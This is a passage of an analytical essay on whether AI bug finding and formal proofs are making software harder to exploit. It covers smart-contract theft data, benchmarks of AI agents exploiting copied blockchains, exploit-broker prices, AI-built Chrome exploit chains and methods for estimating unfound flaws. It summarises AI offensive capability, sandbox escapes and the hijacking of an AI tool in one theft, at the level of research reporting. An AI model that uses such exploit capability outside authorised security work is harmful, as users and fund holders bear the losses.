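For its Patch the Planet campaign, OpenAI paired its models with engineers from the security company Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest. They identified hundreds of issues in 19 open-source projects. Engineers checked each one before reporting it, because the models still produced many false alarms. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 merged patches by 22 June, including new tests and features as well as repairs. Volunteers seem to have welcomed the help. Trail of Bits quotes one maintainer who received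 reports of nine new vulnerabilities in four days, which were better than any other reports that year.

### Searching compared with proving

Mythos found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. A proof that the line was safe would have had to cover the input that triggers the vulnerability, which those tests never tried.

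A proof would also catch many bad patches, such as those that close one route to a buffer overflow and leave another open. But a proof of memory safety would not have caught the image patch with the wrong colors, because nobody had specified what the colors should be.

The same limit applies to Claude's proofs that 239 test programs never crash. On 2 November Anthropic's public list of vulnerabilities contained 12 separate findings in the cryptographic library wolfSSL. Five were memory errors, which proofs of this kind could rule out. The other seven were mistakes in how the library used or checked cryptography, and several let an attacker forge certificates or messages. To rule those out, someone would have to specify what counts as a valid signature, as DeepMind's team did for Signal.

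A bug finder can work without a written specification. In Firefox, a model found that a sandboxed process could send any image to the privileged parent process, which would decode it as wallpaper. There was no crash to detect, since the decoder might be flawless, but a future flaw in it would give an attacker a way out of the sandbox. Developers who had proved the decoder correct would have had no reason to check who was sending it images.

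Finding bugs in released software also leaves a patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. Attackers can use the same models to study each fix. Firefox's source code is open, so they could examine its 423 fixes in April for bugs to exploit on machines that hadn't updated. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months to protect users who haven't updated, but this time it published a small sample early so that other developers would take the models seriously.

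Developers can avoid much of this risk by searching code for bugs before releasing it, as Buterin expects them to. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the engine's developers fixed three within days of introducing them. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as it arrives.

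## Smart contract losses as a test of the bet

Users of a smart contract often cannot fix a security hole by installing a patch, as Firefox users can. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves money by its own rules. Nobody can change its code after launch unless its developers built in a way to replace it. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) collected 541 cases since 2020 in which attackers robbed a contract, and the developers could have replaced the code in only 153 of them. Tornado Cash, a privacy service, has the same problem. When researchers warned that its cryptography was unsafe, all its users could do was withdraw their money (White, *Assume it's cooked*).

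Attackers have other advantages. Anyone can download a contract's compiled code, and for 79 percent of the robbed contracts the source code was public too. An attacker who finds a flaw in a contract can steal money in a single transaction that no bank can reverse, whereas someone who finds a flaw in a browser still has to combine it with other flaws and reach a victim. Developers already hire firms to audit their code, pay bounties to people who report flaws, and sometimes prove properties of their contracts. Because the thefts happen on a public ledger, several security companies can count them.

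### Proving that nobody takes out too much

Take a contract that works as a simple vault and keeps a balance for each user. Its deposit function adds to the caller's balance. Its withdraw function checks that the balance covers the request, subtracts the amount and pays it out. The owner wants a guarantee that no one can withdraw more than they deposited. If D is everything a user has ever deposited and W everything they have ever withdrawn, the specification is:

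- After every transaction, W ≤ D for every user.

This is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof. There are infinitely many possible sequences of transactions, so the proof is by induction. The invariant holds for a new vault, where D and W are both 0. The remaining step is to show that if it holds before a call, it holds afterwards.

That step fails at first, because the withdraw function checks the balance, not D − W. If the balance were 100 when D − W was only 60, the user could withdraw 40 too much. The prover therefore needs a stronger invariant, that the balance always equals D − W and is never negative. A deposit of x raises both D and the balance by x, so the equality still holds. A withdrawal of x goes ahead only if x is at most the balance. It raises W by x and lowers the balance by x, so the equality still holds and the balance stays at 0 or more. W can therefore never exceed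 D.

The order of the steps also matters. The recipient of a payment may be another contract, which can run its own code before the withdrawal finishes. If the vault pays first and updates the balance afterwards, the invariant is false while the recipient's code is running, and that code can withdraw the same money again. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. A proof that requires the invariant to hold when the payment is made fails for this version, and succeeds once the developer moves the balance update before the payment.

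The specification is harder to get right than the proof. If the vault also lets Alice transfer 50 to Bob, he can withdraw 50 without having deposited anything. This breaks the invariant that no one withdraws more than they deposited, even though the contract is working correctly. The developer has to count transfers as deposits by the receiver. Most contracts in decentralized finance (DeFi), which offers trading and lending without a bank, also pay interest or fees, so users should be able to withdraw more than they put in.

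Such contracts usually give each user shares in a pool, and the invariant becomes that a withdrawal never lowers the value of the remaining shares. Suppose a pool has 4 shares and 10 tokens, and someone cashes in one share, worth 2.5 tokens. The contract can pay only whole tokens. If it rounds down to 2, the remaining shares rise to 2.67 tokens each. If it rounds up to 3, they fall to 2.33, at the other owners' expense. Real tokens divide into such tiny units that one rounding error costs far less than a cent, which makes the mistake easy to overlook.

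### Most of the money goes through stolen keys and deceived people

The security company Hacken attributed the $4.0 billion that it counted in 2025 to these causes:

| Cause | Lost in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and other failures of access control | $2,124 million | 53.0% |
| Phishing | $952 million | 23.8% |
| Flaws in contract code | $512 million | 12.8% |
| Rug pulls, in which developers run off with investors' money | $317 million | 7.9% |
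| Other | $100 million | 2.5% |

One theft of nearly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit, distorts these shares. Without it, code flaws would account for about 20 percent.

Code flaws caused an even smaller share of losses in 2026. In the second quarter, Hacken (2026) counted $764 million lost in 67 incidents. Code flaws caused 44 of the incidents but only $87.7 million of the losses, about 11 percent. Access failures (stolen keys, deceived signers and compromised infrastructure) cost $675 million in 21 incidents. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, losses from code flaws had fallen by two thirds and losses from access failures had more than doubled.

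The boundary between these categories is unclear. Hacken's access-control list includes $6.7 million lost because a contract didn't check who could sign orders, and $10.7 million lost because software for shared signing leaked parts of a key. Moving both to the code category would raise its share only to 14 percent. Moving the quarter's largest theft, $292 million from KelpDAO, would raise it to 52 percent, so the result depends heavily on how one classifies that theft.

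The trackers also disagree about totals. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) gives $2.51 billion for 2025, far below Hacken's figure, though Hacken's total drops to $2.7 billion without phishing and rug pulls. For the third quarter of 2026, EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) compares one tally of 268 incidents and $1.28 billion with another of 107 incidents and $1.18 billion. The two tallies differ much less in money than in incidents because a few thefts make up most of the total. In the cases Huang and colleagues collected, the median theft was $49,000 and the average was $2.1 million.

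They do agree about the leading cause. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) ranks wallet compromise as the most expensive type of attack in the first half of the year, with over $444 million lost in 33 of 344 incidents. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that CertiK traced 77 percent of that month's losses to those breaches. However, Hacken still lists smart contracts among the main drivers of losses in the third quarter, alongside supply-chain attacks and keys, and its count of incidents rose from 67 to 107.

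### What failed in the largest thefts

Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, lost over $120 million in November 2025 to an attacker who exploited the direction in which its code rounded numbers. Several firms had audited that code over the years. The theft made up nearly a quarter of the year's losses from code flaws, and an invariant about share values could have prevented this kind of attack.

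A correct contract can also fail because of its compiler. In July 2023 attackers took about $70 million from trading pools on the exchange Curve. The pools' developers had written proper locks against reentrancy in the language Vyper, but three old versions of Vyper's compiler gave each function its own lock when several should have shared one. A proof about the source code would have been valid but would not have prevented the theft. Runtime Verification had avoided this problem in 2020 by proving properties of the compiled code of Ethereum's deposit contract, and it also found bugs in the Vyper compiler while doing so.

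No proof about contract code would have prevented the theft from Bybit in February 2025. The exchange kept a large store of ether in a wallet contract that paid out only when several employees approved. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, the attackers compromised the interface the employees trusted, not the contract. The employees approved a different transaction from the one their screens showed, and the contract carried it out correctly. Fortune (2025) reported that the FBI quickly blamed North Korea for the theft, which was the largest in the crypto industry's history at the time.

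The thieves who took $285 million from the trading platform Drift on 1 April 2026 spent about six months winning over members of its security council, who ended up signing approvals in advance. The thieves then emptied the vaults in roughly twelve minutes. A contract can enforce a delay between approval and payment, and a proof can show that no combination of signatures gets around it. Drift's contract had no such delay. Hacken classifies the theft as operational, but a specification that required a delay would have given the team time to notice.

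KelpDAO is the hardest case to classify. It issued a token called rsETH, backed by ether, and relied on a bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains by locking them on one and releasing them on the other. The bridge released tokens whenever a single verifier confirmed that someone had locked the matching ones. On 18 April 2026 attackers, whom Hacken also links to North Korea, corrupted the information the verifier relied on. They obtained about 116,500 unbacked rsETH and borrowed ether against it on Aave, a lending service, leaving roughly $177 million of bad debt.

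The bridge's code worked as configured, but requiring several independent verifiers would have made the theft much harder. Aave's contracts, parts of which the company Certora has formally verified, also worked as configured. A proof that a loan always has enough collateral assumes that the collateral's price is correct, and here the price was wrong because the tokens were worthless. By contrast, the Taiko bridge lost about $1.7 million in June because a fault in its verification let it accept false proofs of transfers that had never happened.

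The biggest theft so far did not involve smart contracts. In late October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, and The Record, a security news site, reported that the FBI again blamed North Korea. Binance's own investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of its AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that only the AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports losses of $6.48 billion for all of October, about 97 percent of them from Binance. The total for November was $268.8 million. A year's total therefore depends on whether one company's staff fell for a trick, and is nearly useless as a measure of how secure the code is.

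### Losses compared with the money at risk

Software that holds more money without losing more to theft has become safer in one useful sense. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, saw this pattern in decentralized finance (DeFi) in 2025. According to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*, DeFi losses stayed low that year although the value held recovered, whereas in earlier cycles the two had risen together.

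The Defiant's *DPRK Hackers Avoid DeFi Lending Even as On-Chain Laundering Scales* puts the value held at about $50 billion in 2024 and nearly $175 billion by October 2025. Hacken's quarterly figures for DeFi losses add up to $473 million in 2024 and $647 million in 2025. Losses were about 0.9 percent of the value held in 2024. In 2025 they were 0.4 percent of the October value, or 0.6 percent if the year's average was halfway between the two values.

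That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the code got better. New money may have gone mostly to a few large, well-tested contracts, which would lower the rate even if every contract stayed as risky as before. Monitoring also helped. Chainalysis points to the lending service Venus, which was warned of suspicious activity 18 hours before an attack in September 2025, paused its contracts and recovered the funds within hours. The warning came from Hexagate, which Chainalysis owns, so Chainalysis has a reason to highlight the case.

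In the first half of 2026, DeFi losses rose to $884 million. Excluding losses at Drift and KelpDAO, the total was $307 million, close to the pace of 2025.

### Letting AI agents attack copies of real contracts

Researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood on any past day, let an AI agent attack the copy and count the money it takes. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, from research programmes at Anthropic and MATS, did this with SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. They left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. An agent had 60 minutes to find the flaw and write a working exploit, and it succeeded only if it gained at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency. Each model got eight attempts per contract.

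Ten models together robbed 207 of the 405 contracts. The models' training data probably described some of the original thefts, so the results on contracts robbed after that data ended are more informative. Three models robbed 19 of 34 such contracts, for $4.6 million in simulated money. Claude Opus 4.5 alone robbed 13 of the 20 it faced. Two contracts supplied 92 percent of the value, so the success rate is a much better measure of general skill than the dollar figure.

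The team also had two models scan 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left an average profit of $109 per exploit. A real attacker exploited one of the two flaws four days after the agents found it, which is another small piece of evidence against Rescorla's assumption.

These costs favor developers. An attacker had to pay about $1,738 to find one vulnerable contract among thousands, while its developer could have scanned it for $1.22 before launch. But a scan protects only people who run it, and the team found no way to reach one of the two developers, who were anonymous.

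Later models did better. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 thefts that had taken place since the start of the year, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, taking $35 million in simulated money.

SCONE-bench measures only attack, while EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, also measures defense. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. Agents have to find the flaws that human auditors found, repair them without breaking the contract, or drain a contract on a private test blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71 percent on attack, against 33.3 percent for GPT-5 six months earlier. Yukseloglu (2026), writing for Paradigm in *EVMbench*, reports that the best models scored under 20 percent when the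 project began. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best scores on the first release, which had 120 flaws, as 72 percent for attack, 45.6 percent for finding flaws and 41.5 percent for repairing them.

OpenZeppelin (2026) found at least four flaws that EVMBench labelled as severe but nobody could exploit in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, objected that most of the benchmark's audits were public before the models' training ended, so they tested AI agents on 22 thefts that happened afterwards. The best agent found 65 percent of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts to exploit them succeeded. OpenZeppelin and BlockSec, the company behind the second study, both sell security services, so they gain if customers still want human auditors. But anyone can check the invalid entries and rerun the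 22 cases.

Huang and colleagues ran all three tasks on copies of real blockchains. When an agent tried to rob a contract, they told it which function was faulty and scored it by how much of the original thief's profit it matched. They tested a repair by replaying the theft, which had to fail, and some ordinary transactions, which still had to work. These are the best scores in each study, with GPT-5.5's for Huang and colleagues:

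| Study | Found | Exploited | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, first release (February 2026) | 45.6% | 72% | 41.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, 22 recent thefts (March 2026) | 65% | 0% | – |
| Cheng and colleagues, 12 recent thefts (May 2026) | – | 100% | – |
| Huang and colleagues (June 2026) | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

The gap between 0 and 100 percent on recent thefts has at least two explanations. The first is that Peng and colleagues finished testing in early March, before Mythos existed. The second is that their agents had to gather the state of the blockchain themselves, while SCONE-bench supplies the source code and account balances and counts the best of eight tries. AI companies have since replaced all the models in the table, so none of these scores marks the limit of what AI can do.

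Models did better at attack than at repair in every study that measured both. GPT-5.5 stopped 47.9 percent of the thefts in the repair task, but half of those repairs also broke ordinary use. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9 percent but kept ordinary use working in only 1.1 percent, presumably because it disabled whatever the thief had called. As in the buffer example, such a repair satisfies a specification that covers only what must not happen.

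There is little evidence that AI has changed losses yet. Hacken found no theft in the second quarter of 2026 that investigators had tied to AI tools, although an AI-written exploit may leave the same record on the blockchain as a human's. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) reports that Secret Network's developers did blame AI for a $4.7 million theft from their bridge, and says the attackers exploited aging code. Old code is an obvious target. Hacken describes thefts from contracts that developers had replaced and removed from their websites, but that still held money and that anyone could still call directly. New audits and bounties no longer covered these contracts.

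### Whether verified contracts lost less

The trackers don't record whether anyone had proved anything about a contract before it was robbed. SlowMist's log, which had 2,328 incidents by 28 October 2026, gives the target, a description, the loss and the method for each. Even if the trackers did record proofs, comparing losses between contracts with and without them could mislead in either direction. Teams that pay for proofs usually also pay for audits, bounties and monitoring, so their contracts might lose less even if the proofs did nothing. But those contracts also tend to hold more money, which attracts better attackers. And a "verified" contract may have a proof of only one rule about one of its many parts.

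A smart contract's clean record can be weak evidence that its code is secure. Thieves have never emptied Ethereum's deposit contract, but it has no function for paying money out, so a flaw in it would give them little opportunity to steal.

A fairer method is to take the flaws that caused losses and ask whether a reasonable invariant would have exposed them. Failed verification in bridges and faulty logic caused 70 percent of code-flaw losses in the second quarter of 2026. Hacken's examples include contracts that accepted negative amounts and an old vault that miscalculated what it owed. Such contracts break the invariant that nobody can withdraw more than they are owed, so an attempt to prove it would have failed at the faulty line. This method overstates how well verification works, since it is easy to choose the right invariant after the theft. A bridge contract also has no direct access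 to the other blockchain, so the proof has to assume that the bridge's verifier is correct, which was false for KelpDAO.

Reentrancy offers better evidence that defenders can nearly eliminate a well-understood flaw. It accounts for 9 percent of the thefts since 2020 that Huang and colleagues collected, but in the second quarter of 2026 it caused only two thefts, totaling $70,000. Auditors, libraries and automatic tools now guard against it, so proofs are only part of the reason for the decline.

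### How far the lessons carry

Smart contracts are harder to defend than ordinary software in the ways that matter to a thief, but far easier to reason about. A typical contract is tiny compared with a browser. The Ethereum virtual machine processes one transaction at a time, and every computer that repeats the calculation gets the same result, so a proof doesn't have to account for threads that interfere with one another. Contract languages also don't let programmers write to arbitrary memory. The rules about money are unusually easy to state: "Nobody takes out more than they are owed" is much shorter than a description of how a web page should look. Because of these differences, success with contracts would not show that the same methods work for Firefox.

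Ordinary software has advantages that smart contracts lack. Its makers can usually repair it after release, banks can reverse some payments, and owners can restore lost data from backups. A hospital that loses its records is in serious trouble but may get them back. Bybit's thieves, by contrast, had turned 86 percent of the stolen ether into bitcoin within a month.

The role of people with authority is the part most likely to carry over to other software. Drift's signers and Bybit's employees had legitimate power over the money, and the contracts carried out their instructions. A perfectly verified operating system would likewise carry out commands from an attacker who had an administrator's password. Better code can limit the harm, for example by delaying large payments or requiring independent approvals, but only if somebody writes those limits into the specification.

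## Measures of whether deployed software is getting harder to exploit

Security companies can count thefts from smart contracts because blockchains are public. No comparable public record exists for attacks on phones, browsers and servers, so analysts rely on indirect signs, such as the price of an exploit or how soon attackers use a newly announced flaw. AI makes these signs harder to interpret, because better bug-finding tools can shift them in the same direction as less secure software would.

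### What buyers pay for an exploit

Exploit brokers buy zero-day exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Their prices should reflect how hard a target is to exploit, since few people will spend a long time developing an exploit that pays little.

Advertised prices for exploits rose steeply and then levelled off. SecurityWeek, a security news site, once listed top offers of $2.5 million from the broker Zerodium, $3 million from Crowdfense and $20 million from Operation Zero. In 2024, 9to5Mac reported that Crowdfense had raised its offer for iPhone exploits to between $5 million and $7 million. In 2026, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Crowdfense was still offering up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android ones. Apple pays less, but researchers who report flaws to it don't have to keep them secret from its engineers. Apple raised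 its top reward to $2 million in October 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

The pause may only mean that brokers haven't updated their lists. Operation Zero's chief executive told reporters that its competitors were probably paying more than they advertised. Public lists are also only offers, and *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks them below the standard it requires for a confirmed sale. Prices on criminal forums are even weaker evidence. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records a seller asking $17,000 for what was supposedly full access to a current iPhone. That is about 1/400 of Crowdfense's top offer, which suggests the listing was false.

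Comparing targets on a single price list avoids some of these problems because the broker and the date are the same. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* finds that Crowdfense pays much less for flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect an office to the internet, than for flaws in phones. This fits the view that phones are harder to break into, though buyers may also want phone flaws more.

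A deeper problem with tracking exploit prices over time is that a falling price can be good news for defenders. Suppose a phone exploit is worth $20,000 a day to its buyer, who expects it to work for 250 days and will therefore pay up to $5 million. If the phone's maker starts finding and fixing such flaws within 50 days, the buyer will pay at most $1 million, although the phone is no easier to break. If the exploit costs $1.5 million to build, nobody will then build it.

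d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, describes a market that is moving this way. d'Antoine's company, Margin Research, works in offensive security. She calls an exploit a "half-day" if its maker doesn't know about the flaw but AI models are searching the same code so heavily that somebody will probably find it soon. Buyers can't inspect an exploit before paying, and now they also have to worry that it will stop working early or that a rival already has it.

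But a price can also fall because AI has made exploits cheap to produce. In July 2026 a researcher at Searchlight Cyber used $25 of AI to find a way to run code on servers that use WordPress, the website software. *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (Searchlight Cyber, 2026) contrasts that cost with the $500,000 brokers offer for such an exploit. The $25 leaves out the researcher's skill and any failed attempts, but if many people can do the same, brokers won't keep offering $500,000. To tell the two explanations apart, analysts would need to know how long exploits keep working as well as what they cost.

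### How many flaws an attacker has to chain

Modern phones and browsers have several layers of protection, so an attacker usually needs one flaw for each layer. If the necessary number rises, the target has become harder, other things being equal. Researchers built at least three exploit chains against Google's Chrome browser in 2026 with heavy use of AI:

| Builder | Flaws in the chain | Time |
|---|---|---|
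| Calif (June) | 5 | Three months, part-time |
| XBOW (August) | 3 | Six days, after months of preparation |
| Anthropic (October) | 4 | Not published |

These numbers don't form a trend, because the attacks used different routes and ran on different systems. Google's largest payment for an Android exploit, $605,000 in 2022, was for a chain of five flaws.

The work needed to build an exploit chain has changed much more than the chain's length. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model anyone could buy access to. XBOW's agents searched Chrome's source code and drafted the exploits, while people chose the targets and decided which flaws to combine. One of the researchers, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, estimated that the job would have taken four people six to nine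 months before language models. He built the winning chain in six days with about $40,000 of AI use, and Google paid its maximum reward of $250,000. XBOW's first chain had taken two months, so the six days depended on what the team had already learned.

XBOW also built spare parts for its exploit chain, and it swapped one in when it turned out that Google already knew about a flaw in an early version. Suppose a chain has three stages, and each flaw independently has an 80 percent chance of still working when the attacker needs it. The chain works 51 percent of the time, or 88 percent with a spare for each stage. If AI makes spares easy to build, an extra layer of defense protects users much less than the number of layers suggests.

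Anthropic's chain came from an unreleased model, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) notes that outsiders can't check how much people helped it. Apple and Google did credit Anthropic for specific fixes, and Anthropic says it reported 62 critical or high-severity Chrome flaws that Google has fixed, including 13 sandbox escapes. The same model also produced an attack that gives full control of a Linux server over the network, without a login, if the server uses multipath TCP. Buterin's list for the secure core includes operating system kernels, but the core he describes doesn't exist yet on servers running Linux, the kernel that most servers use.

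### Zero-days that defenders catch in use

Each year several organizations count the zero-days that attackers have used against real victims. Google's analysts counted 63 in 2022, 98 in 2023 and 75 in 2024, with no consistent trend.

These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed. *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a flaw in Apple's graphics code that Meta's security team reported and Apple fixed in September 2026. If Meta had missed the attack, that year's counts would not include the flaw, so a company that improves its monitoring will raise the count.

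Better defense can also raise the count of zero-days seen in use. A spy agency that wants access to a phone for a whole year needs one or two exploits if each works for 250 days, and seven or eight if each works for 50. So if defenders disable exploits five times faster, they may see several times as many zero-days, until the agency can no longer afford them.

### From a published fix to a working attack

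The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack that uses it has been shrinking for years. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, put the average at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and five days for 2023.

AI can shorten it further. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Claude Mythos, which turned eight of them into exploits that run an attacker's code. The model also built eight complete exploit chains from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Each chain gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes a similar test with 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. Mythos classified 40 of them as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

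These are laboratory results, and Anthropic points out that real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But defenders may have little time. In the WordPress case, Searchlight Cyber delayed publishing its method over a weekend so that site owners could update, and two other companies worked out the full attack before the weekend ended.

A short time to exploitation reflects attackers' speed more than code quality. Even if a program had only one flaw left, attackers might exploit it within an hour of the fix. The measure matters most for the insecure edge, where new fixes keep appearing, and much less for a secure core that seldom needs them.

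### Counts of published vulnerabilities

Most published flaws get an entry in a public catalogue called CVE. The catalogue grew by about 29,000 entries in 2023 and about 48,000 in 2025. d'Antoine reports that in the year to August 2026 the number of entries rose sharply for almost every major operating system and popular application.

The rise in catalogued flaws can reflect better detection rather than worse software. If a program contains 1,000 flaws and people find 20 of them a year, a tool that finds 300 makes the program look 15 times worse in the year it improves most. Shostack + Friends Blog, written by one of the catalogue's creators, adds that the catalogue was meant to track flaws, not break-ins, and that a small fraction of its entries account for a large fraction of attacks.

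Counts for a single type of flaw are more useful. According to the blog, entries caused by errors in handling text strings have fallen sharply over 20 years because safe ways of copying text are now easier to use than unsafe ones. People have become much better at finding flaws over those years, so the fall is hard to explain unless programmers make fewer of these mistakes. The fall in Android's memory-safety flaws is the best recent example.

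Another measure is the cost of finding a flaw. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested seven publicly available models on one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine that was not in their training data. The best model available eight months earlier ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. By July a model could find it for $43, and by September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI bug-finding, so it benefits from alarming results, and it tested only one flaw.

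Xint kept the software the same and changed the model, so the test measures progress in AI. To measure progress in software, somebody would have to run the same model on each new release of Chrome with the same budget. If it found 40 flaws in one release, 15 in the next and 3 in the one after that, the code would be getting harder for that model to attack, but this would not show what a stronger model could find.

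### How old a flaw is when somebody finds it

Developers can work out when they introduced a flaw, and therefore how long it survived. Google used such lifetimes to estimate how much safer old code is than new code. A fall in the average lifetime would seem to show that defenders are getting faster.

The average age of flaws at repair can mislead when a better tool starts finding older flaws. Suppose developers fix 100 flaws a year, which are two years old on average. If a new tool uncovers 50 more that are 20 years old and developers fix those too, the average rises from two years to eight, even though they have fixed more flaws than before. Fixing the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that Mythos found would raise the average in the same way.

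The age of the flaws that attackers use is a more informative measure. If they increasingly had to rely on flaws in code written in the past few months, that would suggest they were running out of flaws they could find in older code.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

None of these indicators measures how many flaws remain in the code. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If 60 percent of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 60 percent of the fish in the lake.

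For software, two teams search the same program separately. If the first finds A flaws, the second finds B, and M of them are the same, the estimated total is:

N = A × B / M

Suppose one team finds 60 bugs, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50 bugs, or 60 percent, so its 60 bugs are probably about 60 percent of the total, which puts the total at about 60 / 0.6 = 100. The teams found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different bugs between them, so about 20 remain unfound.

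The estimate is rough even when the method works. If chance had put 25 bugs on both lists instead of 30, the estimated total would be 120, with 35 still to find. With 35 on both lists, it would be about 86, with 11 still to find.

The formula's assumption that searches are independent is a worse problem, because similar AI tools tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. For example, a program might have 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, with each tool having a 90 percent chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 10 percent chance of finding any given hard one.

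- Each tool finds 90 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, or 100 in total.
- Both tools find 81 of the same easy flaws and 1 of the same hard ones, or 82.
- The estimated total is 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122.
- Together the tools have found 100 + 100 − 82 = 118 different flaws.

There are 82 flaws left, but the estimate is only 4. If the second tool found nothing that the first had missed, the estimate would be zero. An attacker with a much better tool could find most of the 82.

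Estimates are better when the searchers differ as much as possible. A company could compare the bugs found by an AI with those found by human experts, a fuzzer and a model from another laboratory. They should all search the same code, because searchers that cover different parts will have few bugs in common and the estimate will be far too high.

Software makers already have data for measuring whether their software is getting harder to exploit. When an outsider reports a flaw, the maker knows whether its own staff had already found it, as Google's had with one flaw XBOW reported. If 30 of 50 outside reports are duplicates, the maker is catching roughly 60 percent of the flaws outsiders can find, which is an estimate of d in the breach model. A rising share of duplicates would be good evidence for Buterin's bet.

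In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects separate searchers to find the same flaws more often. He argues that people used to find so few of a program's flaws that two searchers seldom found the same one, but AI is making the search more thorough. He thinks this will eventually favor defenders, but that slow installation of patches will make 2026 and 2027 difficult.

### Breaches that begin with an exploit

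If software gets harder to exploit, attackers should turn to other ways in, such as stolen passwords. Verizon, which analyzes thousands of breaches every year, reported in 2025 that 20 percent had begun with an exploited vulnerability and 22 percent with stolen credentials. The share that began with an exploit had risen from about 15 percent a year earlier, so this measure was worsening before the strongest AI bug finders existed.

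The share of breaches that begin with exploits can change even if software security doesn't. Suppose 20 of 100 breaches begin with exploits, and then AI-written messages double the number that begin in other ways. The exploits' share falls from 20 percent to 11 percent. It would rise if companies replaced passwords with something harder to steal. Many victims also never learn how the attacker got in. The number of breaches through exploits, counted over the same set of organizations each year, would be a better measure.

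Prices suggest that breaking in with passwords was already cheaper than exploiting software. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a 2025 US indictment showed that the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, a small fraction of what a phone exploit costs. Cryptocurrency thieves have also taken far more through stolen keys and deception than through faulty code.

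### Buterin's two charts

The trend line in *My response to AI 2027* shows bugs per thousand lines of code falling between 1990 and 2025. Buterin took the line from a survey by OpenAI's Deep Research tool, which searches the web and writes up what it finds.

The source is the most obvious weakness, but a person doing the same survey would have had most of the same problems. Studies from different decades define bugs differently and cover different programming languages, and some count bugs before release while others count them after. A trend line through them may partly reflect changes in definition. The trend also assumes "top-quality security techniques", so it describes the best teams, who don't write most deployed software.

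Even a perfectly accurate chart would leave out how much code there is. A program of 10 million lines with one bug per thousand lines has 10,000 bugs. If the rate falls to a tenth and the program grows to 100 million lines, it still has 10,000. The chart therefore gives some support to the bet's first claim, that careful developers can write nearly flawless code, provided they keep it small. It provides little evidence about whether phones and servers in use are safer.

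The May 2026 essay has a chart of CVE vulnerabilities over time, and Buterin says that the positive future of cybersecurity essentially depends on that trend. However, the total number of CVE entries has been rising, so a decline can only be real for particular products or types of flaw, or as a rate. Such declines are credible, since Android's memory errors and the old string-handling bugs did decline, probably because of better languages and libraries.

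His view that AI-assisted proof will speed up the trend is harder to support, because those declines happened while searchers were mostly human. The declines show that developers can stop making a known type of mistake, but data from before 2026 can't settle whether they can keep ahead of searchers who improve every few months.

### Official tests against hardened networks

Government evaluators can test AI against a target they have built and secured themselves, so they know what defenses the AI faced. In April 2026, Claude Mythos took over a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then spent five months on a much harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy models the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy,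 our hardest cyber range* (2026), it has stronger security controls, and nobody deliberately left a way in.

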